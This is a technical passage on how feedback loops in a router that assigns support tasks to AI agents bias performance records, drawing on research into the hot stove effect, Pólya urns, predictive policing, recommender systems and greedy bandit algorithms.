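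One experiment suggests that removing selection bias does not always help. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) used a production log that recorded both a click and a like for each request. The click stood in for a judge's score, and the like for what the operator wanted. Removing the selection bias perfectly still left a larger loss than the paper's own method did. The router's bias toward some models had partly cancelled out the click score's bias, so correcting only the first left nothing to offset the second.

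### The hot stove effect

Missing results do more harm than balanced errors would, because a router keeps testing the agents it overrates and stops testing the ones it underrates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

Denrell and March proposed that people and organisations seem averse to risk and novelty because they repeat what has worked. A learner who does this will look risk-averse even with no distaste for risk. An option with variable results is more likely to begin with a very bad one, and a learner who drops it then never finds out whether it was good on average. Denrell and March also found that learning more slowly or less precisely reduces this bias, but keeps the learner longer with options that really are poor.

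The effect can occur even when the learner doesn't give up on an option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes an option whose results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average of those two results is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below the true value.

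This happens because the first two results carry less weight after a good start, when they are two of 12 results, than after a bad start, when they are two of three. A lucky first average of +1 therefore shrinks to about +0.17, while an unlucky −1 shrinks only to −0.67.

Better statistics won't entirely remove the problem. Denrell also considers a Bayesian learner, who starts with sensible expectations and accounts for sample size. Such learners are right on average, but when the results and the starting expectations both follow normal distributions, more than half of them still underestimate the option. A minority make large overestimates, which keeps the average correct.

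Under the hot stove effect, underrated agents stay underrated because they get too little work to correct their ratings, while overrated agents keep working and are corrected when their failures count against them. A loop that stores only successes loses this correction because the gate deletes the failures, so both kinds of error persist. In the worked example, Agent A failed 360 times and its store kept growing.

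A lopsided early record doesn't always leave people with a lasting bias. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The computer first showed them 12 draws from one bag and four from the other, then let them choose freely. The researchers expected people to link the bag they had seen more of with the more common outcome, much as a reader might take a larger success store for a sign of a better agent. They found signs of a lasting bias when people were trying to avoid losses, but not when they were trying to win points. A router may behave differently from a person, but the result is a reason not to assume that every lopsided start leads to a lasting error.

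### When averages come out too low, and when too high

The same asymmetry affects any average computed from the records, even if every failure is kept and every task is equally hard. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that such averages are never too high in expectation, and are usually too low, under two conditions. The first is that if the router would choose an agent with a low average, it would also choose that agent with a higher one, other things being equal. The second is that when the router passes over an agent, that agent's exact results don't affect which of the others it picks. Greedy routing meets both conditions, and so do several common methods that include exploration. With only two agents, the first condition is enough.

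Nie and colleagues give formulas for a very small case that fits agents A and B, whose true success rates are 60% and 90%. Each agent tries one task, and a third task then goes to whichever did better, with ties going to A.

| First results | Chance | Third task goes to | A's average after three tasks, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60% | A | 80% |
| Both fail | 4% | A | 30% |
| A fails, B succeeds | 36% | B | 0% |

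If A succeeds on its first task, the third task always goes to A, because A has either beaten B or tied with it. Weighting each row by its probability gives A an expected average of 49.2%, nearly 11 percentage points below its true rate, and B an expected average of 88.2%, just under two points too low. When A succeeds on its first task, a second task pulls its average down towards 60%, but when A fails and B succeeds, A gets no second task and its average stays at zero.

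The bias comes from giving short, unlucky records the same weight as longer ones. If the desk repeated this trial many times, A would on average receive 1.64 tasks per trial and solve 0.984 tasks, which is exactly 60%. A company that runs the same agents for many customers could therefore avoid the bias by dividing total successes by total attempts, instead of averaging the customers' separate success rates.

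The downward bias holds when the agent and the time of examination are both fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed that the bias can be upward when the results determine when testing stops or which agent gets reported. Suppose an engineer tests A until its first success and then records its success rate. If the true rate is 60%, the recorded rate averages about 77%, because testing always ends on a success.

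Reporting a winner has a similar effect. If two agents both have a true rate of 60% and each tries one task, the better result is a success 84% of the time. When a system favours agents that do well, stops once one is clearly ahead and then reports that agent's average, some of these steps bias the average upward and others bias it downward. Shin and colleagues proved that for one such method, lil'UCB, the reported winner's average is always too high in expectation.

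A year later, in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) considered a company that tests prototypes of an online service and keeps each one whose average revenue crosses a threshold during the test. The averages come out too high across all the prototypes, but too low among those the company drops. A manager who knew only about the overall bias might assume that the rejected prototypes were even worse than they looked, when in expectation they were better.

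An operator reviewing agent profiles could make the same mistake. The agents the router has dropped are likely to be better than their recorded averages, and the current favourite may be worse than its average, so the real gap may be smaller than the recorded one.

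## How a small early lead grows

The last example assumed that agent A received nine times as much work as agent B. The loop can produce such a split by itself, even between equally able agents. An agent with more stored successes receives more tasks, which give it more successes to store, so a few lucky results in the first week can affect the division of work for years.

A simple model of this process is an urn with one ball for each stored success, where each agent has its own colour. When a task arrives, the router draws a ball at random, gives the task to the agent with that colour and puts the ball back. If the answer passes the quality gate, the router also adds a new ball of the same colour. An agent with 30 of the 40 balls has a 75% chance of getting the next task. Real routers read text instead of drawing balls, but the urn lets us calculate the effect of the feedback on its own.

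Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used this model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) to study software that decides where to send police. In their simplest version, a city has two neighbourhoods and one officer. Each day the officer visits one neighbourhood, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and records any new incident found there. The officer discovers no incidents in the other neighbourhood that day. Neighbourhoods correspond to agents, visits to tasks, and recorded incidents to stored successes.

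### Equal agents, unequal shares

Suppose two agents have exactly the same success rate. One might expect their shares of the work to even out over time. Instead, each share settles at a random level, which follows a Beta distribution set by the starting counts. If the agents start with $n_1$ and $n_2$ balls, the probability density of the first agent's final share $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{\,n_1-1}(1-x)^{\,n_2-1} .$$

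The success rate doesn't appear in this formula because a failed task leaves the urn unchanged. A low rate slows both agents equally but doesn't change where they end up.

If each agent starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so in one run out of five, one of the two identical agents ends up with more than 90% of the work. With five seed questions each, as in FlyRoute, 95% of runs would end with the first agent's share between 21% and 79%. Ten seeds each would narrow that range to between 29% and 71%. But if an engineer gives one agent ten seeds and the other five, the first agent gets two-thirds of the work on average, however long the process runs.

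The shares settle because each new ball changes them less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, the total future change in a share has a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points, so the split looks like a stable measurement of some underlying property.

An analyst who had only the list of stored successes from one desk couldn't tell a 70:30 split caused by early luck from one caused by a steady difference in the agents. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the probability of a sequence of draws from the urn depends on how many balls of each colour are drawn, not on their order. Starting from one ball of each colour, the sequence A, A, B has a probability of $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14$, and A, B, A has a probability of $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac24$, both equal to 1 in 12. The draws therefore have the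 same statistical pattern as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand and then fixed. Counting attempts as well as successes would help, because both agents would show the same success rate if the split came from luck.

### A slightly better agent wins, but very slowly

The result changes completely if the success rates differ at all. Suppose the weaker agent succeeds 10% of the time and the stronger one 11%. If the stronger agent holds a share $x$ of the balls, its expected share of the next ball is

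$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x+0.10(1-x)} ,$$

which is larger than $x$ for every value between 0 and 1. Its share therefore has nowhere to settle short of 100%. Ensign and colleagues show that the stronger agent takes everything in the limit, whatever the starting counts.

For a police force this is a serious error. Ensign and colleagues want officers to visit neighbourhoods in proportion to the amount of crime, so the quieter one should get about 48% of the visits instead of almost none. A support desk has a different aim. If Email is the best agent for missing mail, it should ideally get all of those requests. May and Flournoy study nearly the same urn as a way to run clinical trials in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (2009). They regard its limit as an ethical advantage because almost all patients end up on the better treatment. *Multi-color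 Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) describes the same outcome with more than two treatments, where the share of patients on each inferior treatment goes to zero.

The trouble for a support desk is the time this takes. May and Flournoy prove that the weaker option's count grows as a power of the stronger one's, and that the power is the ratio of their success rates, here 10/11. Leaving early chance aside, two agents that start with ten balls each follow

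$$\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{10} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{10}\right)^{10/11} .$$

| Stronger agent's successes | Weaker agent's successes | Weaker agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 81 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 658 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 5,337 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 43,288 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 351,119 | 26% |

Reaching the last row would take more than 12 million tasks. The stronger agent would need over 300 billion successes to push the weaker agent's share down to 10%.

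This slowness is harmful when the better agent starts behind. After the first 100 messages about missing mail, the Domains store held about 63 successes and the Email store about 9, although Email solves 90% of such messages and Domains 70%. If the desk now routed these messages in proportion to the stores, Email would eventually receive most of them. But by the same calculation, its store would draw level only after about 145,000 more messages, which would take 28 years at 100 messages a week.

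Chance can make the wait longer or shorter. In May and Flournoy's theorem, the weaker option's count settles at a random multiple of the power law, so two identical desks could keep different proportions indefinitely. In theory, each desk also keeps trying both options forever, and the average result recorded for each option approaches its true value. A desk that recorded attempts as well as successes could therefore see that Email was better long before the stores showed it.

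Deleting old records speeds up the concentration. In simulations, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a probability of 1% a day, to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial policing product. New successes normally matter less as the urn fills, but deletions keep the urn small, so every success keeps its influence. Suppose the desk keeps only 200 successes in total for two agents with success rates of 10% and 11%. The stronger agent would go from half of the store to 90% of it after about 44,000 tasks. Without deletions, that would take hundreds of billions of successes. A designer who lets old examples expire to keep profiles current would also speed up the concentration. An agent whose last ball expires can't return unless someone adds one by hand.

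### How strongly the router responds to a lead

So far the router has given an agent with twice as many successes twice as many tasks. It could also respond to past successes more weakly or more strongly than this. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse a family of rules that covers both cases. The probability of choosing agent $i$ is proportional to $n_i^{\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the size of its store. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the original urn, and with $\beta = 0$ every agent is equally likely to be chosen.

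When $\beta$ is below 1, each agent's share of stored successes settles at a value that doesn't depend on the starting counts. This value is proportional to the agent's success rate raised to the power $1/(1-\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so agents with success rates of 11% and 10% end up with stored successes in the ratio 121 to 100, or about 55 to 45.

| Power $\beta$ | Stronger agent's share of stored successes | Stronger agent's share of tasks |
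|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 52.4% |
| 0.9 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |
| 2 | Approaches 100% or 0% | Approaches 100% or 0% |

A power just below 1 gives little practical protection, though. A theorem that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite implies that, for equally good agents and a power of 0.9, halving an early imbalance takes about 1,000 times as many successes as the stores already hold. At powers below 0.5, the imbalance shrinks at the ordinary rate for random samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

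When $\beta$ is above 1, a single agent eventually receives every further success. To see why, suppose each agent collects successes on its own clock, and its average wait for the next one is 1 divided by the product of its success rate and $n^{\beta}$, where $n$ is the number it already has. The order in which the two agents' successes arrive then has the same probabilities as the order of new balls in the urn. With $\beta$ at 1, the waits shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so both agents go on collecting forever. With $\beta$ at 2, the waits shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only about 1.64. An agent can then collect infinitely many successes in a finite time. Whichever agent does so first gets all of them before the other's next success, so the other receives no more.

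Small leads matter a lot under such a rule. If two equally good agents have 104 and 96 successes and $\beta$ is 2, the leader has about an 84% chance of taking over completely. If they instead start with ten successes each but have abilities of 10% and 11%, the weaker one still takes over roughly 36% of the time.

When the stores are already large, the winner is easier to predict. With $\beta$ at 2, the agent with the highest product of success rate and store size usually wins. That product is 0.7 × 63, or 44, for Domains and 0.9 × 9, or 8, for Email. Even with stores this small, Domains would almost certainly win, and waiting 28 years would no longer help. Greedy routing by store size is the extreme case, in which the power is infinite and every task goes to the largest store.

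Economists call this lock-in. In the 1980s W. Brian Arthur used urn models to explain how one technology comes to dominate another, as VHS dominated Betamax in video recording. In Pemantle's account, Arthur's simplest model has buyers choose between two equally good computers in proportion to existing sales, and each computer's market share settles at a random value. If growing sales also make a product cheaper to produce, buyers' choices can become proportional to existing sales raised to a power above 1, and one product, possibly the inferior one, takes the market.

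Nobody knows which power describes a language model that reads profiles. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that such feedback functions are hard to measure in any real system. FlyRoute limits examples, which keeps a store of 2,000 from looking ten times as impressive as a store of 200. But its router names a single agent, so a small difference between profiles can decide every similar task. An operator could estimate the power roughly from the logs by checking whether an agent's traffic relative to the others more than doubles when its store doubles. The agents and the mix of tasks would need to stay the same over the period compared.

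### Evidence that does not depend on the router

Police files also include crimes that residents report, which can come from neighbourhoods that no officer visited. The support desk could get similar records from a weekly test in which all four agents answer the same questions, or from messages that customers choose to send to a particular agent. Seed questions aren't a substitute, because they arrive only once and later records soon outnumber them.

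Ensign and colleagues add such reports to their urn and calculate where it settles. Let $w$ be the weight of the independent evidence and $1-w$ the weight of the evidence that depends on the router. Let $q$ be the weaker agent's success rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the share it would have if the router had no influence on the evidence. For success rates $\mu_1 < \mu_2$, the weaker agent's actual share settles at

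$$s = \tfrac12\Bigl(1+k-\sqrt{(1+k)^2-4qk}\Bigr), \qquad k = \frac{w(\mu_1+\mu_2)}{(1-w)(\mu_2-\mu_1)} .$$

For success rates of 10% and 11%, this gives:

| Weight of independent evidence | Weaker agent's final share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Even a little independent evidence prevents a complete takeover, because the weaker agent's store keeps growing independently of the router. But the distortion disappears only when the router-dependent evidence has no weight, and it is larger when the agents differ more. For agents A and B, with success rates of 60% and 90%, equal weights would leave A with 35% instead of 40%.

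The calculation assumes that the independent reports are accurate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports vary with the area and the type of crime. A weekly test at the desk would have a similar weakness if its questions suited some agents better than others.

An older model also shows how misleading a limit can be. In an urn Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, each draw adds balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Unlike in the original urn, where the limit is random, the shares converge to 50:50, but halving an imbalance would take about $10^{150}$ times as many draws as had already taken place. Independent evidence must likewise arrive in reasonable quantities to matter within the life of a support desk.

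### Dropping records to correct the count

Ensign and colleagues also propose removing the distortion by discarding some incidents. If the software sends the officer to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, incidents found there should be nine times as common in the file as those from the other neighbourhood, even when crime is equal. After each discovery, the system therefore draws a second ball and files the incident only if the ball's colour differs from that of the neighbourhood visited. Incidents found in the heavily policed neighbourhood then have a 10% chance of being filed, compared with 90% for those found in the other.

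Applied to agents A and B, which received 900 and 100 tasks, the rule would work as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 540 | 90 |
| Chance of keeping each one | 10% | 90% |
| Successes kept, on average | 54 | 81 |

The kept successes are in the ratio 54 to 81, the same as the true success rates of 60% and 90%. But to get this ratio, the desk throws away 495 of its 630 successes. Giving records different weights would achieve the same correction without deleting any.

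To test the method, Ensign and colleagues simulated pairs of neighbourhoods in Oakland, using the city's past drug incidents as the starting balls and estimates of drug use as the true rates. For the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents, the correct split of officers was 56.7% to 43.3%. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the uncorrected urn moved towards sending every officer to the first neighbourhood. Adding residents' reports, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The corrected urn moved towards the right split both with and without residents' reports.

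Over 300 simulated years, the predictions from an implementation of PredPol's method varied wildly from one run to another. Filtering the input data, without changing the method itself, kept the predictions around the right value, though they were still noisy. A company could in principle filter the data going into a router it buys from someone else in the same way, provided the router reports how likely it was to choose each agent.

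A desk with three or more agents would have to adapt the rule, because keeping a success only when the second ball has a different colour no longer gives the right proportions. If three equally good agents receive 80%, 10% and 10% of the tasks, the rule would store their successes in the ratio 16 to 9 to 9 instead of equally. The chance of keeping a record has to be inversely proportional to the agent's chance of being chosen. This can't work for most agents under a greedy router, because their chance of being chosen is zero. The rule also doesn't detect wrong grades, because it discards false and real successes alike.

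With the correction, a router that follows the urn divides tasks in proportion to success rates. Email would get 56% of the missing mail and Domains 44%, and the desk would solve about 81% of the messages. Sending everything to Email would solve 90%. The corrected record is useful for estimating how good each agent is, but a desk shouldn't divide the work in the same proportions.

### What happened in music markets and recommender systems

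One company's history can't show whether its outcome was luck, because there is nothing to compare it with. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports an experiment, known as Music Lab, that solved this problem by running several histories side by side. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. About a fifth of the participants chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were divided among eight separate worlds, where they could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

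Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world, by more than chance differences between independent groups would explain. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. So quality affected a song's success, as it does in the urn with unequal rates, and so did early luck.

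Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a random order with their download counts. In the second, the page ranked them by downloads, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. This fits the idea that a steeper response to popularity makes small leads more important. The comparison isn't perfect because 36% of participants were female in the first run and 74% in the second, but Salganik and colleagues doubt this had much effect.

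A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested what happens when the early record is false. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that unpopular ones seemed popular, and let 12,207 participants listen and download. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A badly chosen set of seed questions could likewise give an agent a false early profile that becomes true over time.

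False leads don't always last. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover from a small minority share if enough people choose it despite its unpopularity, because their choices then encourage others. A router that gives substantial weight to a message's content could have a similar effect. The FlyRoute experiment looks more like self-correction than a runaway lead, since accuracy on Server Hardware recovered from its early fall and the developers' fixed descriptions gave the router evidence that the loop couldn't alter.

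Recommender systems add retraining. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports simulations of communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, with each simulation repeated ten times. In one version, the system collected data for 50 rounds, trained once and then made recommendations for another 50. In the other, it started recommending after ten rounds and retrained on all past data in each of the remaining 90.

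In a simulation of recommendation systems, researchers measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, it rose beyond that level for every method except random recommendation, and users got no corresponding benefit. The worst-served users tended to be those whose choices had converged most. At a support desk, the comparable failure would be sending unusual messages to the agent that handles the common ones. Because the users were simulated and the recommendation methods simple, the size of the effect is weak evidence about a modern router, but the difference between training once and retraining repeatedly is relevant to a system that keeps rewriting its profiles.

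Researchers can look for such effects in real data without rerunning history, but only by making strong assumptions. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) uses a single snapshot of a set of ratings to estimate how much recommendations influenced them. The method scored the first Music Lab run at 0.107 and the second at 0.151, correctly ranking the second as more influenced. Three sets of film ratings from the MovieLens website scored between 0.28 and 0.38. The method assumes a particular kind of recommender whose influence stays limited, so it excludes runaway feedback by assumption.

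Other recommender results carry over less well because users' interests change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a simulated user saw five items at a time, and each click or refusal altered the user's interest in that item. Over 5,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests narrowed to the same five items under every method except random choice. More accurate knowledge of the user sped up this narrowing, while two standard methods that include exploration slowed it. Even random recommendations would eventually push interests to extremes. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items so that the system never has to show any one item too often.

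A desk with four agents can't keep adding new ones, but its problem is also somewhat different. Jiang's simulated user becomes more interested in the items it is shown, so the system's predictions come true and the user's original taste is gone. The people who make the items may change too, though *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) notes that experiments have rarely included producers alongside consumers. By contrast, an agent with a fixed model, instructions and tools doesn't change with the traffic it receives. Email would still solve 90% of the messages however many the router sent to Domains, and a test could show this at any time. The router's mistaken early estimates would start to become true only if agents learned from the work they received.

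## Why neglected agents stay neglected

In the urn model, an agent with at least one stored success keeps some chance of getting the next task. A greedy router always picks the agent that looks best, so a single unlucky result can shut an agent out permanently.

Suppose two agents handle the same kind of task, with true success rates of 80% and 70%. The router records both successes and failures. It tries each agent once, then always picks the one with the higher recorded success rate. There is a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) that the better agent fails its trial and the weaker one passes. The better agent's recorded rate is then 0%. The weaker agent's rate falls from 100% towards 70% as it handles more tasks, but its first success keeps that rate above 0%, so the router never tries the better agent again.

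The router can make the same mistake in other ways. If both agents fail their trials, the first to succeed afterwards gets all the later tasks. With ties broken at random, this is the weaker agent 47% of the time. If both pass, the better agent may fail its second task and drop to 50%, while the weaker agent's record may never fall that low. These cases bring the total risk above 23%.

Bandit theorists measure the effect of such mistakes as regret, the number of successes lost compared with always using the best agent. A router stuck on the weaker agent loses 100 successes in every 1,000 tasks for as long as it runs. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the loss is at least 23 per 1,000 tasks in the long run. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks, whereas with the best algorithms that explore, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

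### Why a few more trials don't solve it

An engineer might respond by testing each agent five times before going live, but the chance of a permanent mistake would still be at least 11%. The better agent would fail all five tests only 0.03% of the time, but it can be neglected permanently without failing them all. If it passes three out of five, its record is 60%. The weaker agent's true success rate is 70%, so once it is ahead, its record may never fall as low as 60%. If the better agent passes four, its record is 80%. The weaker agent's record eventually drops below that, and the router returns to the better agent.

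*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. In its motivating example, customers read every past review of two products and buy whichever looks better, which is how a greedy router behaves. When the two options are close in quality, the risk that almost everyone ends up with the worse one shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of initial trials of each, so quadrupling the trials only halves this minimum risk. The risk can fall much faster once $N$ is large compared with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in success rates. For a difference of 10 percentage points, $1/\Delta^2$ is 100, so five trials per agent is far too few for that faster decline.

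Marking down options with short records, as Qiao's router does, doesn't help either. Banihashem and colleagues proved the same minimum risk for rules that do this as for plain averages. Under such a rule, a newcomer that starts badly has even less chance of a second trial.

A customer who gets a bad answer usually writes again, which gives the desk a second attempt, but these retries may not be enough to end an agent's neglect. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies people who each make several choices in a row and so have some reason to try an unfamiliar option early on. Each attempt carries a small penalty, and people can also stop trying. The population still gets stuck on the worse option with positive probability, however long the fixed run of choices is, and whether people care about their total, best or worst result.

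The result depends on people being free to choose the favourite again. A desk could instead have a fixed rule that passes every unsolved message to a different agent. If Domains fails on 30 of every 100 missing-mail messages and the rule sends them to Email, Email gets a steady supply of work. But those 30 messages would be the hardest for Domains, so Email's success rate on them would probably understate its ability.

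### Decoys

Whether a greedy router can get stuck depends on what it could infer about the agents it isn't using. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) formalize this in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They start with a set of possible lists of success rates, each with one rate per agent. The router is given this set but not told which list is correct. At each step, it uses least squares to find the list that best fits the results so far, then picks the agent with the highest rate on that list.

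A decoy is a false list that the router's own choices can never disprove. Its favourite agent isn't really the best one, but it gives that agent's success rate correctly. At the support desk, the true rates for missing mail are 70% for Domains and 90% for Email. A list with 70% for Domains and 50% for Email is a decoy. A router that believes it sends every message to Domains, and Domains solves 70% of them, exactly as the decoy predicts. In symbols, if $f^*$ is the true list, $a^*$ the best agent, $f_d$ the decoy and $a_d$ the decoy's favourite agent, then

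$$f_d(a_d) = f^*(a_d) < f^*(a^*) .$$

A problem with no decoys is called self-identifiable. In such a problem, learning the exact success rate of any inferior agent is enough to show that it's inferior. Suppose the engineer knew that the two agents' success rates add up to 160%. Once the router learned that Domains solves 70%, it could conclude that Email solves 90% without sending Email anything. Knowing that the best agent solves at least 80% would also be enough, because Domains' 70% would then be too low for it to be the best. Without background knowledge of this kind, there is nearly always a decoy. Taking the true list and lowering the rates of all the better agents usually produces one.

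Slivkins and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of possible truths, greedy routing's regret grows only logarithmically if there are no decoys, whatever data it starts with. They also proved that if there is a decoy and the router starts with one trial of each agent, it has a positive probability of forever choosing the agent that would be best if the decoy were true.

The success half of the proof considers an inferior agent that the router uses repeatedly. After enough tasks, the agent's recorded average is so close to its true rate that every list with a different rate for it fits the data worse than the true list does. The router therefore picks only lists with the right rate for this agent. Since there are no decoys, every such list ranks some other agent higher, so the router stops using the inferior one.

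The failure half requires two chance events. First, the single trial of every other agent has to come out close to what the decoy predicts, which in the desk's case means Email has to do badly. Second, the running average of the agent the decoy ranks highest has to stay close to its true rate afterwards. Each event has a positive probability, and they are independent because they concern different agents. If both happen, the decoy fits the data best at every step, so the router keeps choosing the decoy's top-ranked agent.

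The theorem guarantees very little about how likely this is. The minimum probability has the form

$$e^{-cK/\Gamma^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of agents, $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference that separates the decoy from the other possible lists. With four agents and success rates that go up in steps of 10 percentage points, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 400. If $c$ were 1, the guaranteed minimum would be around $10^{-174}$, far too small to matter to anyone. The real probability can be much larger, as the two-agent example shows. A designer can use the theorem to find out whether permanent neglect is possible, but needs a calculation or a simulation to find out whether it's likely.

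The absence of decoys is also weaker evidence for greedy routing than it seems. Slivkins and colleagues show that in problems without decoys, any method works if it avoids agents it has already measured and found to be inferior. The background knowledge supplies the information that exploration would otherwise have to gather.

Neglect may do less harm in large catalogues. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier results in which greedy choice does well because very many options are nearly as good as the best. If 30 of a company's agents could handle a request equally well, an unlucky start for 20 of them would leave 10 good ones in use. The support desk has only one agent that solves 90% of missing-mail messages, so an unlucky start for that agent would leave no equally good substitute.

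### When greedy routing works

So far we have treated all tasks as alike. A real router considers each task before choosing an agent, and an agent that looks worse overall may still look best for some tasks. The router would keep sending it those tasks and getting new evidence about it, even if no one had designed the router to explore.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, found conditions under which this is enough. They describe each task by a list of numbers $X$, and each agent has its own list of weights. An agent's expected result on a task is the sum of the task's numbers multiplied by the agent's weights. Let $u$ be the difference between the two agents' estimated weights. The router picks the first agent when $X^\top u$ is positive and the second when it is negative. The condition, which they call covariate diversity,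 is that for every possible $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr) \ge \lambda_0 > 0 .$$

In words, whatever the router's current estimates, the tasks it would give to either agent must be common and varied enough to estimate all of that agent's weights. Each agent therefore receives at least a share $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of the tasks, where $x_{\max}$ is the largest possible length of $X$. For two agents, greedy routing then has logarithmic regret, which is as good as any method can achieve.

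A small example shows how much the condition assumes. Suppose each message is described by a single number, +1 if it concerns mailboxes and −1 if it concerns domains, and both kinds are equally common. If the router rates one agent higher on mailbox messages, the change of sign means it must rate the other higher on domain messages. Each agent therefore gets half the work, however wrong the estimates are. Adding a constant to the description lets the router rate one agent higher on both kinds. If it does, it sends the other agent nothing, and the condition fails. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, also criticize the condition for implying that each agent is the better choice for a fixed share of tasks.

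Raghavan and colleagues require much less variety. Their tasks can follow almost any pattern as long as each description includes a little random noise. Greedy choice, updated in small batches, then comes close to the best average regret any method could achieve on the same problem, because the greedy router's data would be enough to simulate any other method, only more slowly. But they assume that one set of weights covers every option, so a result from one option is informative about all the others. That assumption suits a website choosing among news articles described by topic and length better than it suits separate agents, because a router can learn little about what Email can do from Domains' results.

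*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) compares greedy choice when all options share one set of weights and when each option has its own. With shared weights and slightly noisy descriptions, greedy choice works with no initial data. With separate weights, it needs a "warm start", a number of observed results for every option before it begins. That number doesn't depend on how long the system will run, but it rises as the noise gets smaller. Without enough initial results, greedy choice has a constant probability, in some problems, of losing successes at a steady rate forever.

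FlyRoute's router uses five seed questions to decide where to send the first tasks. The agent never answered these questions, so they contain no information on how well it does. A warm start in this sense would instead have each agent answer a sample of questions and would record its failures.

### What kind of problem a text router faces

A router that reads written profiles partly resembles both the favourable and the unfavourable cases. Customers phrase the same problem in many ways, which acts like the random noise in the descriptions. For example, a message that mentions both a new domain and a full inbox might go to Email, even though most missing-mail messages go to Domains. Such accidents keep evidence coming in when two profiles are close, but they do little when Email's profile covers only passwords and spam and Domains' profile names the customer's exact problem.

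FlyRoute was close to the favourable case because each of its agents was the obvious choice for some of the questions, much as covariate diversity requires. It improved almost as much without exploration as with it.

A steady flow of work isn't enough, though, if it gives the router no evidence about the skill in question. Email answers password questions all day. In a linear model, those answers would help estimate all of Email's weights, including the ones that matter for domain moves. A router built on a language model may make some similar inferences, such as that an agent good at mail settings probably understands mail servers. But an agent's skills also depend on its tools, and the router couldn't learn from password resets that Email can now read domain records.

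It seems more realistic to make a weaker assumption, called a Lipschitz condition, that an agent does about equally well on similar tasks. Under this condition, Slivkins and colleagues found that decoys exist in almost every case, even when the router sees each task before choosing. The decoy now assigns a favourite agent to every kind of task and has the right success rate for each of those pairings. The desk could have accurate figures for Email on passwords and for Domains on missing mail, and still be wrong about Email on missing mail.

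Decoys can also appear in linear problems if some feature belongs to only one option. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case where one option's value depends entirely on a weight that affects none of the others. If a router's estimate of this weight is too low, it never picks that option, and no amount of data from the other options can correct the estimate. A tool that only one agent has creates the same problem.

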